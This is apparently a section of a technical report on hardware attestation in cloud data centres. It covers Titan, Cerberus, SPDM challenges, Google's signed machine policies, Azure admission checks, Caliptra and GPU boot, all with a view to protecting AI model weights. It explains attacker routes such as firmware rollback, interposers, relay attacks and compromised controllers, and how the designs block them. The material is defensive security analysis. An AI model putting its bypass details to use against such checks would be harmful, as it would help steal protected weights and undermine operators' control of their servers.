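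A forger would therefore want the Scribe's signing key, which could make a fake manifest look genuine. Google registers each of these keys at an in-person ceremony, under the same kind of quorum rule as the signing key for Titan's firmware. The Scribe holds its private key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Each time it starts, it must fetch an encrypted copy from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt the copy. Someone who unplugs and steals a Scribe gets a chip without its signing key, and would still need the Google service to send the encrypted copy again.

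It matters that the secret originates inside the chip, because anyone with a copy could impersonate the chip indefinitely. The DICE standard also allows a manufacturer to know the UDS, and Google's open profile includes a method in which the factory generates the secret elsewhere, writes it into the chip and destroys the original. A verifier cannot tell whether the factory destroyed it. Savagaonkar and Porter wrote in 2017 that Google stored each chip's "keying material" in the registry, which left it unclear whether the registry held secrets. The 2025 account mentions only the manifest and its public key.

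Savagaonkar and Porter describe an offline certificate authority for Titan. A chip can request an identity certificate from it, and a quorum of administrators can check the request against the registry before issuing the certificate. Cerberus chips have a comparable certificate chain, which according to Microsoft's online documentation leads back to a Microsoft certificate authority.

A cloud company that buys chips from other vendors can issue its own certificate for each device on arrival. The Open Compute Project draft points out that this protects devices already in the fleet if someone later steals the vendor's signing key. But the company still depends on the vendor when it enrols a device, and an attacker may have extracted the UDS in transit. To address this, some designs, including Caliptra, let the new owner burn extra random data into the chip, which derives a second identity from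 that data and the UDS. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a similar separation between a Creator Identity and an Owner Identity in an open-source security chip.

### How Titan locks out old firmware

Keys that depend on the exact firmware do not by themselves stop an attacker from reinstalling an old release. When the firmware changes, the old keys disappear and their certificates stop working. The Open Compute Project draft warns that reinstalling the old firmware brings back the same keys, so the certificates work again. The operator therefore needs a way to mark the old release as unacceptable.

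Under the Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft, a revocation list can name a firmware measurement instead of a single certificate, and verifiers then reject every device that reports this measurement. A verifier can also require a minimum security version number. This number is part of the signed firmware, so an attacker can't raise it without invalidating the signature. Because the number rises only with a security fix, an operator can still go back to an earlier release with the same number if the newer one is unreliable.

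Both methods depend on a verifier requesting the version number. Titan also uses this number to derive its keys (Google Cloud, 2024). When the chip starts, its bootloader checks the firmware's signature, reads the version number and passes it to the hardware that derives keys. Firmware at version X can then obtain keys for version X and earlier versions, but not later ones.

Google does not publish the circuitry behind this rule. A chain of hashes is one simple way to get the same effect:

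K(v − 1) = H(K(v))

The hardware starts from a secret key for the highest firmware version it will ever support and hashes it repeatedly to get the keys for lower versions. If K(v) is the key for version v, firmware version 7 receives K(7). It can hash K(7) to get K(6), and hash again to get K(5), but it can't feasibly get K(8) because that would require reversing the hash.

Suppose researchers find a serious vulnerability in version 7 of Titan's firmware. Google installs version 8 across the fleet, then issues each machine new credentials that only K(8) can decrypt. If an attacker reinstalls version 7 on a chip, the firmware still starts normally because its signature is genuine, but it can't obtain K(8), so the new credentials stay encrypted. The attacker also can't present it as version 8, because the chip's endorsement of each signature includes the firmware version. Version 8 can still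 derive K(7) and read everything the machine sealed before the update.

The lockout applies only to secrets resealed under the new version. Version 7 running on that chip can still read any copy of data sealed under K(7). Google can revoke an old login credential, but if the sealed secret is a key that decrypts stored model weights, revoking the machine's credentials doesn't stop a thief who already has the encrypted file. The owner would have to re-encrypt the weights with a new key, and any copy of the old file would still be exposed.

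Until the Trusted Computing Group added a feature called firmware-limited objects, users of ordinary TPMs could only assume that the chip was running the expected firmware, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices*. The change also covers keys tied to security version numbers. Google contributed to it and uses it in its latest Titan chips.

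### What a genuine chip leaves unproved

Google's registry can establish that a Titan chip is authentic, but not that the board around it is unaltered. In principle, an attacker could connect a genuine Titan to a flash chip containing approved firmware while the processor boots from another flash chip, and every signature would still be correct. Google's threat model includes an attacker with access to the bus between the processor and the root of trust who tries to obtain the machine's decrypted credential. Google's newer machines reduce this risk by putting roots of trust inside larger chips, which leaves fewer exposed wires.

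A current version number does not mean that the firmware has no bugs. Google can raise the number only after someone has found and fixed a vulnerability. Until then, the flawed release has the highest version number and receives every key. Flaws in DICE itself are even harder to detect, because DICE does not measure its own code. If that code is updatable, the manufacturer can modify it without changing the CDI. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft acknowledges that some of the trust has to come from design reviews, factory audits and physical security, none of which a verifier can check over the network.

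## How a machine's measurements decide whether it may receive work and keys

Once a verifier has confirmed that a security chip is genuine and runs acceptable firmware, it can use the chip's measurements to check the rest of the server. Google and Microsoft use such measurements to decide whether a server may run jobs, exchange traffic with other machines and obtain decryption keys.

### How measurements accumulate

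A server measures many pieces of software as it boots, but its security chip has only a few registers to hold the results. The chip combines them with the extend formula that TPMs and Cerberus share, in which each new value is the hash of the old value joined to the next measurement. In a toy version, the register has two digits and starts at 00, each measurement has three digits, and the "hash" is the remainder after division by 97.

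1. The boot firmware's measurement is 412. Joined to 00, it makes 00412. Dividing by 97 leaves 24, so the register now holds 24.
2. The measurement of the kernel, the core of the operating system, is 286. Joined to 24, it makes 24286. Dividing by 97 leaves 36, so the register ends at 36.

If someone alters the firmware so that its measurement is 413, the register goes to 25 and then to 66. If the original two measurements arrive in the opposite order, the register ends at 68.

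The toy hash would let altered firmware hide its own change. The firmware measures the kernel in this example, so it could report 256 instead of 286 and bring the register back to 36. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a value that cancels out an earlier change.

An intruder could also try to clear the register and enter 412 and 286 again. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) therefore forbids designs that let software alone reset the measurements without also resetting the system they describe. When a device resets, its registers return to zero, and it must record the reset as a measurement.

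A final value of 66 shows that something changed but not what changed, so the server also keeps a log of the individual measurements. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* states that Azure's hosts submit such a log. A verifier can recalculate the final value from the log and compare it with the register value that the chip signed. An intruder may be able to edit the log, but the edited log will no longer produce the signed value.

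Designers also have to choose what to measure. The Open Compute Project requires measurements of everything that affects a device's security, including its code and settings. It excludes data that changes often without affecting security, because each change would make a healthy machine fail the check. A less obvious thing to measure is the serial number built into a flash chip, which can reveal that someone has swapped the chip.

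### The challenge and the signed reply

A verifier can question a device with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines pairs of messages, and a full exchange can use seven of them:

| Verifier sends | Device returns | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | VERSION | Agree on a version of SPDM |
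| GET_CAPABILITIES | CAPABILITIES | Find out what the device supports, such as signed measurements |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | ALGORITHMS | Choose the hash and signature methods |
| GET_DIGESTS | DIGESTS | Get hashes of the device's certificate chains, to skip any chain the verifier already knows |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | CERTIFICATE | Get a full certificate chain |
| CHALLENGE | CHALLENGE_AUTH | Test whether the device holds the matching private key |
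| GET_MEASUREMENTS | MEASUREMENTS | Get the measurements, signed if the verifier asks for a signature |

The CHALLENGE message contains a nonce, a random 32-byte number that the verifier should never reuse. The device adds its own random number and signs a transcript that includes both numbers and the earlier messages. If someone between the device and the verifier altered one of those messages, for instance to make them agree on a weaker algorithm, the verifier's copy of the transcript would differ and the signature check would fail.

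Skipping known certificate chains saves time, but a malicious device could send the hash of a healthy device's chain. The Open Compute Project points out that the malicious device would then fail the challenge, because it doesn't have the healthy device's private key.

The request for measurements has its own nonce, which shows that the signature is new. The measurements may be older, because SPDM allows a device to return values that it calculated at its last reset. A verifier that needs fresh values from such a device has to reset it first. The Open Compute Project requires devices that use SPDM to return fresh measurements every time. It also requires the challenge, which is optional in SPDM.

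Cerberus has its own challenge protocol that does the same job as SPDM, and the Open Compute Project accepts the message formats of either. Cerberus uses a Device Capabilities message where SPDM uses GET_CAPABILITIES, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

Devices do not always meet the specifications. NVIDIA (2025) lists SPDM 1.1 for collecting measurements from its network devices, but the Open Compute Project's 2023 text requires version 1.2 or higher.

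The verifier also needs trustworthy expected values, because an intruder who could change them would not need to forge any measurements. In OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, a specification from an open-source firmware project for roots of trust, the device's signed report includes the address of a file of expected values. The verifier fetches the file and checks its signature, then compares the measurements with the expected values and confirms that the security version number is high enough. The operator can accept the machine, reject it, restrict its use or ask for more evidence.

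The Open Compute Project lets operators decide whether to admit a device that cannot attest, or one whose certificate expired while it sat in a warehouse. An operator that admits such devices will have server parts it cannot vouch for.

### Google's policy for each machine

A manufacturer's list of expected values can show that a network card runs a genuine release, but not that the card belongs in this server or should still be running that release. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a scheme that covers both with a separate signed policy for each machine.

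Many of Google's machines have several roots of trust. One might measure what booted on the host processor, while another measures what booted on a network card with a processor of its own. The policy lists every root of trust in the machine that takes measurements, and gives for each one:

- the root certificate that the verifier should use to check its signatures
- its unique hardware identity
- the firmware version that the root of trust itself should run
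- the expected measurement of each boot stage that it reports
- its name and its physical location in the machine, which the automated repair systems use

Google's control plane, the central software that manages the fleet, builds the policy from two sets of records. One describes the machine's hardware and changes whenever a technician repairs or upgrades the machine. The other lists the software the machine should run.

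The control plane signs the policy and stores it on the machine it describes. If an intruder controls that machine and edits the policy, the signature reveals the change. Google chose this arrangement for reliability, because job schedulers can then check a machine without querying a central database that might be down.

An intruder could still swap the policy for an older one that has a genuine signature and permits vulnerable firmware. To prevent this, each policy has a unique revocation serial number, and Google revokes the old policy when the intended hardware or software changes. Verifiers keep a local copy of the revocation list, which Google updates in the background. A verifier could therefore accept a revoked policy until it receives the latest list, although Google can send urgent updates quickly.

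Google checks machines at several points, including just before the scheduler assigns them a job. On bare-metal servers, Google also power-cycles the whole machine between customers and confirms its measurements, which should expose firmware the previous customer left behind.

At each check, the verifier fetches the policy, checks its signature and serial number, and sends a nonce to every root of trust. The baseboard management controller (BMC) can carry the messages. Each root of trust signs its own reply, so a compromised BMC could block a reply but not change it unnoticed. If everything matches, the machine receives the job and short-lived task credentials, which the job needs to make any meaningful use of Google's networked services.

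### A network card with outdated firmware

In this hypothetical example, a server has one root of trust for the host and another on the network card. Researchers have found a flaw in version 11 of the card's firmware, so Google is installing version 12 across the fleet. The control plane issues policy 5002 for this server and revokes policy 5001, but the update fails on this card, which keeps running version 11. The values below are invented.

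| | Policy 5002 expects | The server reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the host's root of trust | T-208 | T-208 |
| Host boot firmware | 6b1e | 6b1e |
| Host kernel | 90d7 | 90d7 |
| Identity of the card's root of trust | N-551 | N-551 |
| Firmware of the card's root of trust | f203 | f203 |
| Main firmware of the card | c44a (version 12) | **7d19 (version 11)** |

Every signature is valid and five of the six values match, but the scheduler gives the server no work or task credentials. The repair system receives an alert and tries to reimage the machine (reinstall its software). If this brings the card to version 12, the server passes the next challenge and returns to service.

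An intruder might want to keep version 11 to exploit its flaw. Presenting policy 5001 would fail because Google has revoked it, and replaying an old reply would fail because its nonce would be wrong. Changing the measurement from 7d19 to c44a in transit would invalidate the card's signature, and blocking the card's reply would leave part of the policy unmet. The intruder would have to defeat the card's root of trust or gain control of the system that writes and signs the policies.

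### What happens after a failure

Google says that bugs in software rollouts cause most attestation failures. If failures increase during a rollout, Google's systems automatically stop it and alert engineers. If reimaging does not fix the affected machines, the engineers return to the previous version or release a corrected one. A machine receives no customer jobs until it passes attestation.

According to Google, the main root of trust on its newest boards also stores backup firmware for critical devices and can restore it over separate wiring, even if the network and the PCIe bus have stopped working. These boards can therefore repair corrupted firmware without a technician. Google does not mention this ability in its accounts of the Titan chip alone.

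Most attestation failures are accidents, so a single failure is weak evidence of an attack and automatic reimaging is efficient. But reimaging could also erase the traces of a real intrusion. On Azure, Microsoft instead blocks all communication with a host that fails, opens an incident, and returns the host to service only after investigators have looked for the cause and for signs of compromise. Microsoft says thousands of Azure hosts go through reboots, operating system refreshes or repairs every day, so it has many to check.

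Neither company says how many of its failures turn out to be attacks. For servers that handle model weights, investigating before reimaging is the better policy. Reimaging makes a server safe to use again, but the owner still needs to know whether someone copied the weights and which other servers the intruder reached.

### Credentials that open only after a correct boot

Google also uses measurements to decide whether a machine can communicate with the rest of the fleet. Each production machine has a machine credential, made up of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before exchanging traffic. A machine without a working credential cannot take part in its cluster, the group of machines it works with.

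Google seals this credential to the software that the machine should boot. Google Cloud describes the process in five steps:

1. Google's automation starts a software update and tells the credential service which versions it intends to install.
2. The credential service asks the machine's Titan chip for a sealing key that works only if the machine boots those versions.
3. The service compares the conditions attached to this key with the intended versions.
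4. If they agree, the service issues a new credential and encrypts it with the sealing key.
5. The machine stores the encrypted credential on disk. At later boots, Titan decrypts it only if the measurements meet the conditions.

Google handles a vulnerable kernel much as it handles vulnerable Titan firmware, by issuing new credentials that only the fixed version can decrypt. A machine that boots the old kernel again, whether because of a failed update or an attack, cannot decrypt the credential on its disk, so it stays out of the cluster until the repair systems fix it.

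Google calls this implicit attestation. If a machine can use its credential, it must have booted software that met the conditions. Other machines can infer this from their ordinary certificate check, without sending a nonce or comparing measurements, so the method adds almost no work when machines connect.

An explicit challenge is slower, but a failed one can show which component is wrong, while a credential that stays locked shows only that some condition was not met. The challenge also requires a root of trust in the machine to reply at that moment. A working credential is weaker evidence of the machine's present state because Titan makes it available to the operating system after boot. An intruder who later took control of the operating system might copy the private key and use it elsewhere until Google revoked it.

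The two methods also differ in what they cover. Google Cloud says sealing ensures that a machine's application processors, which run its main software, booted the intended code. In the network card example, Titan would release the machine credential because the host booted correctly, and only the explicit challenge would detect that the card was running the outdated version 11.

### Admission to the Azure fleet

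Azure uses both a verifier and sealed credentials. Every Azure cluster has a Host Attestation Service, which runs in a locked-down environment and compares each host's evidence with a policy. The service checks that secure boot is on, that the host has the right lists of trusted and revoked signatures, and that debugging was off at boot. According to Microsoft's Cerberus documentation, the service also uses measurements from Cerberus.

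If the host passes, the service issues credentials sealed to that host's identity and to specific register values. Sealing them to the host defeats a relay attack, in which a tampered host forwards the service's requests to a healthy host and returns the healthy host's responses. The tampered host might pass the check this way, but only the healthy host could open the credentials.

Newer Azure servers also have Azure Boost, the controller that admits only systems with an approved security configuration. Boost keeps Azure's management software off the processor that runs customers' workloads, so a customer who breaks out of a virtual machine does not automatically control that software. Microsoft's announcement does not specify which measurements the admission check uses or how the check relates to the Host Attestation Service, so it is hard to judge how thorough the check is.

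### Making a storage key depend on the evidence

A key service can check a machine again when the machine requests a key. In Google's storage systems, the machines that hold the drives never store the encryption keys permanently, and their storage software must get the keys from a key management service. Before releasing the keys, Google can require evidence from Caliptra blocks inside the chips about the identity of the server's root of trust and the integrity of its firmware.

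Google does not publish the exact exchange, but it could follow the pattern of the key release in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The key service would also check that the server belongs to the fleet and that its storage software has permission to read the data. The server would keep the key only in memory and lose it when the power goes off, so someone who stole a drive would get only encrypted data.

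A file of model weights in such a system is protected like any other file, but only while it is in storage. The storage server decrypts the data and sends it to any client with permission to read it. If that client is an AI server with malicious firmware, the check on the storage key does not help, because the storage server passed it. Encrypting the network connection doesn't help either, because the compromised server is the one receiving the data.

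To protect the weights all the way to the accelerators, the key service has to check the server that will run the model, and several other things must be true:

- The owner encrypts the weights before uploading them, with a key that the storage system does not hold. Otherwise the storage system can deliver readable weights to a server that never attested.
- The evidence covers every component that handles the unencrypted weights or can read the memory that holds them. This may include accelerators and network cards as well as the host.
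- The private key that unlocks the key service's reply never leaves the attested server. This prevents the relay attack that Azure's sealed credentials block.
- The policy is up to date. If it still permits firmware with a known flaw, a vulnerable server will receive the key.
- Nobody can get the key or the unencrypted weights another way. If 999 servers have to attest and one old test server does not, an intruder will go for the test server. An administrator who can edit the key service's policy is just as dangerous, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example of a compromised AWS account showed.

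Keeping the key inside a chip removes only part of the risk. Microsoft says Azure's Integrated HSM lets authorised software on the server use a key without receiving it. An intruder therefore can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. But an intruder who controls the authorised software can use the chip to decrypt data. Even if the chip protects the key that decrypts a model's weights, the server still has to hold the decrypted weights to run the model.

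Google's description of conditional key release covers storage services and does not mention model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe releasing a key to weights based on attestation, but theirs is a reference design and does not show that any cloud company uses it. Google and Microsoft also document a check on each host before it takes customers' work. If a customer runs a model in a virtual machine on one of these hosts, that check gives the weights some indirect protection. But the key to the weights depends on the host's measurements only if the owner of the weights or the cloud company sets up the key service to require them.

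## Caliptra, a root of trust inside the processor

A separate security chip such as Titan checks firmware over wires on the server board. Someone who opens the server could attach an interposer, a device that reads or alters what passes between two chips, and feed the processor different firmware after Titan has approved the genuine copy. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the draft specification of an open-source root of trust, an attacker with reasonable skill can bypass a separate chip's checks with an interposer.

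Caliptra is a small block of circuitry that chip makers build into a larger host chip, such as a CPU, a GPU or the controller of a network card or drive. The host chip reads firmware from outside, hashes it and passes the hash to Caliptra over internal wires. An interposer on the flash connection can still alter the firmware on its way in, but this changes the hash, so the verifier receives a measurement that doesn't match the expected one. The host chip must run the same copy that it hashed, because the interposer could supply different firmware if the chip read the flash again.

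### Why four companies published the design

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. The Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* described it as a reusable block for future CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, now develops the hardware design and firmware. Anyone can use them for free, but the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance slides *Caliptra* (2025).

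Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell already put separate root-of-trust chips in their servers, but SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* pointed out that the industry had no standard root of trust for individual chips. A cloud company that buys processors, accelerators and drives from several makers would have to assess a different secret design in each. A Microsoft blog post, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), says the Caliptra design is published so that outsiders can examine it and every device can have the same basic protections. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) is one such examination.

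When many makers use the same design, a single flaw could affect CPUs, network cards and drives from all of them at once. A buyer can read the published code but can't tell whether a factory built a particular chip from it. Makers who want to use the Caliptra trademark for the newer, larger version must leave its main blocks unchanged, but this safeguard is legal rather than technical.

### From power-on to a signed report

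In its basic form, Caliptra does not decide whether the host chip's firmware may run. It proves the chip's identity, checks its own firmware and stores the host chip's measurements. A typical boot goes as follows:

1. The hardware starts two boot ROMs, one in the host chip and one in Caliptra.
2. Caliptra's hardware reads the seed of the device secret from the fuses, which hold it in encrypted form, and decrypts it with a key that only this hardware can use. Caliptra's ROM uses the secret to derive the device's first key pair but can't read the secret itself. The hardware then erases the secret.
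3. Caliptra's ROM opens a shared buffer called the mailbox, and the host chip's ROM puts Caliptra's firmware into it.
4. Caliptra's ROM compares the firmware's public keys with hashes in the fuses. It checks two signatures, one from the chip maker and one from the chip's owner, such as a cloud company. It rejects firmware whose security version number is lower than the number in the fuses.
5. The ROM starts the first mutable code, which is the first piece of firmware that the maker can replace. This code derives keys for the runtime firmware and starts it. The runtime firmware handles all later requests.
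6. The host chip's ROM measures the host chip's own first firmware and sends the measurement to Caliptra before running that firmware. Each later stage does the same for the next.
7. When a verifier sends a nonce, Caliptra signs it with a key whose certificate contains the measurements.

The owner's signature lets a cloud company block firmware that the chip maker has signed, but only if the company burns a hash of its key into the fuses. Otherwise Caliptra accepts whichever owner key comes with the firmware and records that key in a certificate, where a verifier can check it.

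The keys follow the DICE pattern, with one additional identity for the owner. Each item in this chain signs the certificate of the next:

manufacturer → device → owner's version of the device identity → first mutable code → runtime firmware → signing key

The owner's version depends on random data that an owner can burn into a new chip. Caliptra has two 16-byte slots for this data. According to the Open Compute Project, Caliptra boots and produces its certificate chain in less than 200 milliseconds.

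Caliptra's ROM can store only eight measurements before the runtime firmware starts. If the host chip sends more, it must turn attestation off until the next full restart.

A more serious limit is that Caliptra receives only a hash of the host chip's firmware in this arrangement, and it has to accept the hash that the host chip sends. The CHIPS Alliance specification's table of threats lists no countermeasure for false measurements from the host chip. The owner therefore has to trust the host chip's ROM as well, and Caliptra's licence does not require the chip maker to publish that ROM.

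### The mailbox and identities for other components

The other parts of the host chip send requests to Caliptra through the mailbox. The mailbox holds 128 KiB, although CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* gives 16 KiB for one mode of version 2.1. To use the mailbox, a component first reads a lock register. If the mailbox is free, the hardware locks it for that component and blocks writes from all others until the exchange ends. The component writes a command, the length of the data and the data itself, then signals Caliptra to start and waits for the status to change.

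The hardware enforces this order but does not check what a command means. The firmware has to interpret whatever arrives, so a bug in that code could let an attacker who controls another part of the chip break into Caliptra.

One of the services behind the mailbox is the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), which issues identities for other components. If part of a GPU has to answer an SPDM challenge but has no protected secret of its own, it can have Caliptra sign the answer. Caliptra derives a key from its own secret and the measurements it has stored, signs the answer with that key, and supplies a certificate that lists those measurements. The private key never leaves Caliptra, which allows its use only while the measurements in the certificate match the current ones.

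### Recording updates made without a restart

Caliptra's runtime firmware can change while the server is running. This saves downtime, but it can also hide part of a chip's history.

Suppose version B of the firmware has a serious flaw, while A and C are sound. One chip moves from A to C, and another moves from A to B and then to C. Both now run C, but an intruder may have used the flaw in B to tamper with the second chip before its last update.

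Caliptra therefore keeps two kinds of register. The current register shows only C on both chips. The cumulative register uses the extend formula, so its value after A then C differs from its value after A, B, C. A verifier replays the log of updates and compares the result with the cumulative value. An intruder could have altered measurements in Caliptra's ordinary memory while B was running, but not the entry for B in the cumulative register.

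This record complicates sealing. Caliptra doesn't seal secrets itself, but a TPM can seal a secret so that it opens only if Caliptra can use a particular DPE key. That key depends on the update history of the host chip's components. If a processor's microcode has been updated from version A to B to C, a restart shortens the history to C alone and changes the key. Before restarting, the server has to use Caliptra to calculate the public key that will apply after the restart, then seal the secret again for that key. Otherwise, it can't open the secret afterwards.

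### From measuring firmware to controlling it

Version 1.0 leaves updates and recovery to other parts of the chip or server. In a control chip from Axiado, for example, Caliptra measures the firmware of a separate block called Secure Vault, which handles secure boot, updates and recovery. Caliptra's designers argue that this division does not weaken security, because someone with physical access can disable recovery wherever it is. The argument is sound for physical attackers, but the division left each chip maker to write its own update and recovery code, with its own mistakes.

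Version 2.0 added a larger package, the Caliptra subsystem. It includes controllers for the fuses and for the chip's life cycle, as well as a small processor called the Manufacturer Control Unit, which runs the chip maker's own firmware. In subsystem mode, a component on the server board, typically the baseboard management controller (BMC), supplies the firmware at each boot:

1. The BMC sends Caliptra's firmware in pieces of up to 256 bytes, and Caliptra's ROM checks it.
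2. The BMC sends a signed manifest that contains the expected hashes of the host chip's firmware. Caliptra checks the signature.
3. The BMC sends the control unit's firmware. Caliptra writes it to memory that the control unit cannot access yet, hashes it and compares the hash with the manifest. If they match, Caliptra lets the control unit run it.
4. The control unit fetches the rest of the host chip's firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each piece.

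Caliptra can now block firmware as well as record it. An intruder who controls the BMC could withhold an image but could not get an altered one past the hash check. After the control unit has started, however, blocking depends on the chip maker, who has to connect Caliptra's approval signal for each image so that the image cannot run without it.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Specification in March 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
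| 1.1 | September 2024 on the project's roadmap | Faster signature checks |
| 1.2 | Not on the roadmap as a separate release | Checks of host-chip firmware against a manifest |
| 2.0 | Specification in July 2025 | The subsystem and post-quantum signatures |
| 2.1 | Hardware design in October 2025 | Post-quantum key exchange and storage keys |
| 2.2 | Preview in August 2026 | Firmware delivery over USB 2.0 |

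CHIPS Alliance (2026) previews version 2.2 in a programme of talks for an October summit. Chip makers can still use versions 2.0 and 2.1 in the older passive mode. The version number on a data sheet therefore does not show whether Caliptra controls the chip's firmware or only stores its measurements.

### Adams Bridge and the cost of cryptography

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures in Caliptra 1.0's certificates. Servers stay in use for years and nobody can replace the ROM in a finished chip, so the designers had to prepare before such a computer existed. Microsoft's *Accelerating industry-wide innovations in datacenter infrastructure and security* introduced an accelerator called Adams Bridge for this purpose.

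Adams Bridge speeds up cryptographic methods that researchers expect to withstand quantum computers. In Caliptra 2.0 it handles ML-DSA, a signature method. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced that Caliptra 2.1 would use Adams Bridge 2.0, which adds ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key. ML-KEM protects against an attacker who records encrypted traffic now and waits for a quantum computer to decrypt it. If the traffic contained the key to a model's weights, the attacker could decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted weights years later, although by then the model might be worth little.

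Each certificate in version 2 has both an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA signature. A forger would have to break both methods to deceive a verifier that checks both. An ML-DSA signature, the newer kind, takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for an elliptic-curve signature.

The complete version 2.1 subsystem contains 1,640,145 logic gates, according to Bryankel. About 62% of them are in the cryptographic accelerators, the key vault (protected storage for keys) and the circuits that move keys. The rest are in the processor cores and the interfaces. The Open Compute Project's specification for version 2.0 gives Caliptra's area as about a quarter of a square millimetre, which is tiny compared with a server processor.

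### L.O.C.K. and the keys inside drives

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores, but anyone with its key can read the data. Caliptra 2.1 includes OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management), a scheme for keeping such keys away from firmware. Bryankel credits the scheme to Microsoft, Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

The drive stores its data key only in encrypted form. When the drive needs the key, Caliptra's hardware decrypts it into the key vault and copies it directly to the drive's encryption engine. The chip maker sets the destination address, and nobody can change it until the next full restart. Firmware can start this process but cannot read the decrypted key. L.O.C.K. also supports secure erasure that the drive can attest to, which is useful when a cloud company retires a drive that held model weights.

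An intruder who takes over Caliptra's runtime firmware can create a new data key and so expose whatever the drive writes with it. Data written before the break-in should stay protected, because the firmware can't recover the older keys by itself.

The draft specification describes an exception in which the firmware handles a copy of the data key under a single layer of encryption. Malicious firmware that obtains this copy can send the key to the drive's encryption engine without the access keys normally required. The firmware must therefore erase the copy immediately after use. L.O.C.K. mainly protects stolen or discarded drives, since a drive in a running server still decrypts the weights for its host.

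### Which products contain Caliptra

The best public evidence of Caliptra's use in products concerns management chips, and few of the announcements name a product. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) lists AMD, ASPEED and Axiado as having built version 1.x into products.

Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit, a chip that manages and protects a server. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reports that ASPEED's AST2700, a BMC chip, includes Caliptra. The version is probably 1.x, because ASPEED is on the 2024 list. Lattice (2026) describes the AST1840, a newer management controller from ASPEED and Lattice with a root of trust based on Caliptra 2.x.

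Less detail is available about the chips that process customers' data. In July 2025 the Open Compute Project described Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for AMD's server chips and for the chips that Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds, meaning that the companies had committed to including it in a product generation. It did not name the chips or give a shipping date. Slides from Microsoft (2025) list Caliptra as one of five parts of Azure's hardware security design. Google's account of its storage systems also mentions Caliptra blocks inside chips.

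AMD is the only maker of server CPUs on the 2024 list, but the list doesn't identify the AMD product. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports that AMD's newest server processor has post-quantum cryptography in its root of trust. Caliptra 2.x would provide this, but so could AMD's own design. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra and NVIDIA engineers contributed to the specification, but none of these announcements identifies an NVIDIA GPU or network card that contains it. This is the most important gap for model weights, because the accelerators hold the weights unencrypted while the model runs.

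It is unclear whether AWS uses Caliptra. Amazon is not a founder or one of the three companies on the 2024 list, and all the contributors named in the 2.1 specification work for AMD, Google, Microsoft or NVIDIA. In its own whitepaper, AWS identifies the Nitro Controller as its root of trust. AWS could still be using Caliptra in a chip it hasn't described. It also rents out servers with AMD processors, so Caliptra could be in its data centres without being part of Nitro.

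### What the chip maker has to get right

The published design covers only part of what makes a finished chip secure. The chip maker provides the fuses and must prevent replaceable firmware from reading the secrets in them. It must also ensure that the fuses keep their values for the life of the chip, for example by storing extra copies.

In subsystem mode, Caliptra can generate the seed of the device secret with its own random number generator, but the maker may instead generate the seed elsewhere and write it into the fuses. A dishonest or careless factory could then keep a copy of the seed or give the same seed to several chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Integration spec* requires the internal random number generator in subsystem mode. In passive mode, a maker can connect a different generator, and if its output is predictable, an attacker may be able to guess keys.

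Physical protection also depends on the maker, because the specification leaves the chip's physical layout to them. The specification calls for defences against glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power or clock to make it skip a check, and against attempts to infer keys from power use, but how well these defences work depends on the layout. The threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, although the specification calls for makers to shield the fuses so that reading them this way would destroy the chip.

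A debug port can expose everything inside a chip, so Caliptra erases its keys or replaces them with test values when the host chip signals that debugging is on. If the host chip's maker connects that signal wrongly, someone could open the chip's debug port while Caliptra continued to sign reports as if the port were closed.

A verifier can check some of the maker's choices remotely. Caliptra's certificates show whether debugging was locked, whether the owner's key is in the fuses, and whether someone has turned off the check that blocks old firmware. But these entries only record the signals and fuse values that Caliptra received, so a chip with faulty wiring could still produce a certificate that looks correct.

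## Extending the checks to accelerators, network cards and management controllers

A server can pass every check on its host processor while one of its GPUs runs altered firmware. That firmware could copy the unencrypted weights from the GPU's memory without touching the host. Some network cards and baseboard management controllers (BMCs) can access the host's memory. Each device therefore has to prove what it is running, and the verifier has to confirm that the devices that answered are the ones in the server.

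### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

NVIDIA publishes little about the security processors inside its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the start-up of the H100, a data-centre GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. It goes roughly as follows:

1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor. That processor's own boot ROM checks the same firmware again.
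2. The NVIDIA driver on the host sends the GPU the firmware for a second processor, the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources.
3. The Foundation Security Processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first part of this firmware and starts it. The first part then verifies and loads the rest.
4. The System Processor starts a third processor, SEC2, which checks commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory.

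The GPU loads part of its firmware from the host each time it starts. An intruder on the host can send an altered file, but the GPU will not run it without NVIDIA's signature.

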